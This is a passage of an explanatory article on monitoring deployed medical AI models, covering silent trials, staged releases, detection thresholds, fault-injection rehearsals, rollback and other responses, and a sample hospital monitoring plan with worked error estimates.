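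Specialists typically needed 19 minutes per case with the algorithm's help and 44 without it. The algorithm had often run for more than an hour on the large images before failing, so waiting for it could take longer than doing the work by hand. A weekly table of failures by scanner model would probably have revealed the pattern months earlier.

Since staff can't monitor every possible group, it is reasonable to track groups for which a failure would be especially harmful, such as the oldest patients, and groups of patients tested on the same scanner or laboratory analyzer. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also recommends checking ethnic groups.

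### Testing a new version on live patients

When a hospital replaces a model, it can run the new version alongside the old one and hide the new scores from staff. As in the silent trials described earlier, a failure in the new version at this stage harms nobody, however long it takes to detect.

Running both versions on the same patients also saves a lot of labeling. Suppose that on 2,000 yes-or-no decisions a day, both versions are wrong on 10, only the old one is wrong on 10, and only the new one is wrong on 50. The old version's error rate is then 1% and the new version's is 3%. The versions disagree on 60 cases, and exactly one of them is wrong in each. If experts label just those 60, they find 50 mistakes by the new version and 10 by the old one, so one day's cases are enough to reject the new version. They don't learn either version's total error rate, because they don't label the 10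 cases where both are wrong.

Recorded outcomes would distort this comparison. If nurses act on the old version's warning and prevent a deterioration, a new version that gave no warning will look correct. The experts should therefore judge whether the patient needed attention, not only whether the patient deteriorated.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If a trial needs 100 outcomes and two occur each day, it takes 50 days to enroll enough patients. If the model predicts events within 30 days, the last outcomes can take up to another 30 days to appear. Even a long silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the scores.

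The next step is a staged release, in which the new version's scores guide care for a small share of patients. Google advises comparing this group with patients still on the old version over the same period. Comparing this month with last month would also pick up any other changes between the two months. Google also recommends choosing a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that reflect real problems for users, and running only one staged release at a time.

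With a tenth of patients on the new version, the hospital has 200 relevant decisions a day, still more than the 50 its experts can label. If the experts concentrate on this group, detection takes no longer than in a full release. A company that relies on complaints detects failures more slowly in a partial release, because a tenth of the users will produce only about a tenth of the complaints.

Staged releases can also miss problems, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another set of problems, in spring 2026, to three changes in the company's programming tool.

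| Change | Dates | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 – April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 – April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, to reduce long waits, and reversed it after users said they preferred better answers. The second was a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

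Anthropic found the third problem much faster because its engineers were already investigating. They removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests than they had before release. One test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

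### Thresholds, owners and rehearsals

In the hospital example, staff took seven days to accept the alarm, which allowed 280 excess errors. Much of that time is spent deciding what counts as a failure and who may act, both of which the hospital can settle in advance.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans used at Stanford Health Care that state what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what that person should do if it changes. According to *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, some organizations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together these three have the necessary knowledge, but one of them still needs the authority to switch the model off at night without consulting the others.

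Plans for surveillance after deployment seem uncommon. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included one. IHI reports that most organizations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

The interval between reviews adds to the delay. If a committee meets every 14 days, an alarm goes unreviewed for 7 days on average. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes safety rules in a form that software can read, gives the example of an AI system that sorts patients by urgency. A clinical board reviews the system every 14 days, which would be too slow for a five-day limit. But if the system ever assesses a patient without vital-sign data, a plan to withdraw it takes effect without waiting for the board.

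*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. A warning can lead to a quick investigation, while a stop suspends the system if patients may be in danger. This lets the hospital set a sensitive warning threshold without constantly switching off a working model.

A hospital can test its alarm, its staff's response and its fallback by deliberately introducing a fault. Engineers in other fields do this routinely. ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for testing safety mechanisms in cars, and Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours. The hospital could replace blank lactate results with zeros in a copy of its data feed, without telling the staff on duty. It would then measure how long it takes for the alarm to go off, the responsible person to answer, and the fallback to take over. Scores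 computed from the altered data must never reach nurses caring for patients.

Rehearsing a failure with an injected fault measures the human stages of the delay, which statistical tests leave out. It also reveals simple problems, such as an alarm that goes to someone who has left the hospital. But people can inject only the faults they have thought of, and a few successes prove little. After four successful rehearsals in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of failure is still 53%.

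### Choosing a response

Once staff confirm a failure, they have several options. The times below are rough estimates for a hospital that has prepared for each option.

| Response | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Minutes | Staff may do worse without the model |
| Roll back to the previous version | Minutes to hours | Doesn't help if the model hasn't changed |
| Restrict use to unaffected cases | Hours | The failure may be wider than it seems |
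| Recalibrate | Days to weeks | Doesn't correct the ranking of patients |
| Retrain | Weeks or months | The new model may learn from faulty data |

Rolling back is the natural response when a new version has caused the failure, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. In 2025, Anthropic rolled back its word-selection change for Sonnet 4 even though it couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. In the hospital, restoring the earlier laboratory software would stop the zeros, but restoring an earlier version of the model wouldn't help.

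Restricting which inputs a model is used on keeps most of its benefit. Mayo did this when it stopped sending large images to its artery algorithm. The hospital could likewise withhold scores for patients with a lactate value of zero and ask nurses to check on them in the usual way.

Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, so it works well if a fault has halved every score. It would work poorly for the zeros, which lower only some patients' scores. Raising everyone's score would produce unnecessary warnings for the unaffected patients, and the affected ones would still rank too low.

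Retraining is the slowest option, and it can do harm if the old model's warnings have altered the outcomes. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends considering it only after an investigation has found the cause. Retraining works best for lasting changes, such as a new guideline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* says retraining is hard to time because doing it too often can make a model unstable and doing it too rarely lets performance decay.

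*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* advises choosing the response by the level of risk. Even before confirming an alarm, a hospital can calculate whether switching the model off is worthwhile. Suppose it handles 2,000 cases a day, and the rate of serious error is 1% with a working model, 3% with a failing one and 2% when nurses work without one. Switching off prevents 20 errors a day if the alarm is true and causes 20 if it is false, so it is worthwhile only if the alarm is more likely true than not. If the nurses' error rate without the model is instead 1.2%, switching off prevents 36 errors a day or causes 4, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is true is above 10%.

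A hospital with a good fallback can therefore act on much weaker evidence, but it has to know that the fallback works. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that disabling an AI judge may remove a safeguard if the judge blocks unsafe outputs or identifies urgent cases, and recommend verifying the fallback before release. Nurses who have relied on scores for years may also be out of practice at deciding whom to check.

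### A monitoring plan for the hospital

The plan below aims to limit any failure to 200 excess errors. The thresholds are examples that the hospital would need to adjust using its own records.

| Check | How often | Alarm | Who acts | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, units, range and missing values | Every score | Any impossible value, such as zero lactate | IT lead on call | Withhold the affected scores; nurses do standard checks |
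| Number of scores and age of the data | Hourly | No scores for an hour, or results much later than usual | IT lead on call | Tell wards to do standard checks |
| Test patients, including one with a lactate test in progress | Nightly and after every software update | Any unexplained change in a score | Data scientist | Reverse the latest update |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care after a low score | Daily | CUSUM score passes its threshold | Clinical lead | Switch off, then investigate |
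| 50 random decisions, labeled by experts after two days | Daily | CUSUM score passes its threshold | Data scientist | Second review within a day |
| Calibration and AUROC from final labels, overall and by group | Monthly | Outside limits set in advance | All three | Investigate, then recalibrate or retrain |

The input check would catch the laboratory fault within hours. Even if staff took a full day to withhold the affected scores, the fault would cause about 40 excess errors instead of 1,800.

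The first three checks would miss concept drift of the same size. The expert sample would take 9 to 17 days to confirm it, with 2 days for labels, 6 to 14 to gather enough evidence, and 1 for the second review. That delay would result in 360 to 680 excess errors. To meet the limit with this check alone, even with a well-tuned threshold, experts would have to label about 150 cases a day, which would take 25 hours of expert time.

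Counting transfers is faster because the count covers every patient. Suppose a quarter of serious errors lead to an unplanned transfer within two days. There are normally 5 unplanned transfers a day, and the failure raises this to 15. A CUSUM score designed to detect that increase, with one false alarm in ten years, needs about two days of data by the first-order formula. Adding two days for the transfers to occur and one day to respond gives a lag of five days, just within the limit.

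A smaller failure takes longer to detect but does less harm each day. If the rate of serious error rises only from 1% to 1.5%, there are 10 excess errors a day and the permitted lag is 20 days. A second CUSUM score designed for this smaller rise would need about 15 days to detect it, making the total lag about 18 days.

The intensive care unit has to tell the monitoring team whenever it changes its admission policy, because the change would affect the count. The count also leaves out both unnecessary warnings and errors that harm patients without sending them to intensive care. The expert sample covers these, but more slowly.

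For a new version of the model, the hospital also runs a silent trial, then releases the version to a random tenth of patients and concentrates the expert labels on that group. Twice a year, it injects a fault and times the response. If the clinical lead takes three days instead of one to answer the alarm in a rehearsal, a real failure with the same delay would last seven days and cause 280 excess errors. In that case, the hospital needs a deputy who can switch the model off.
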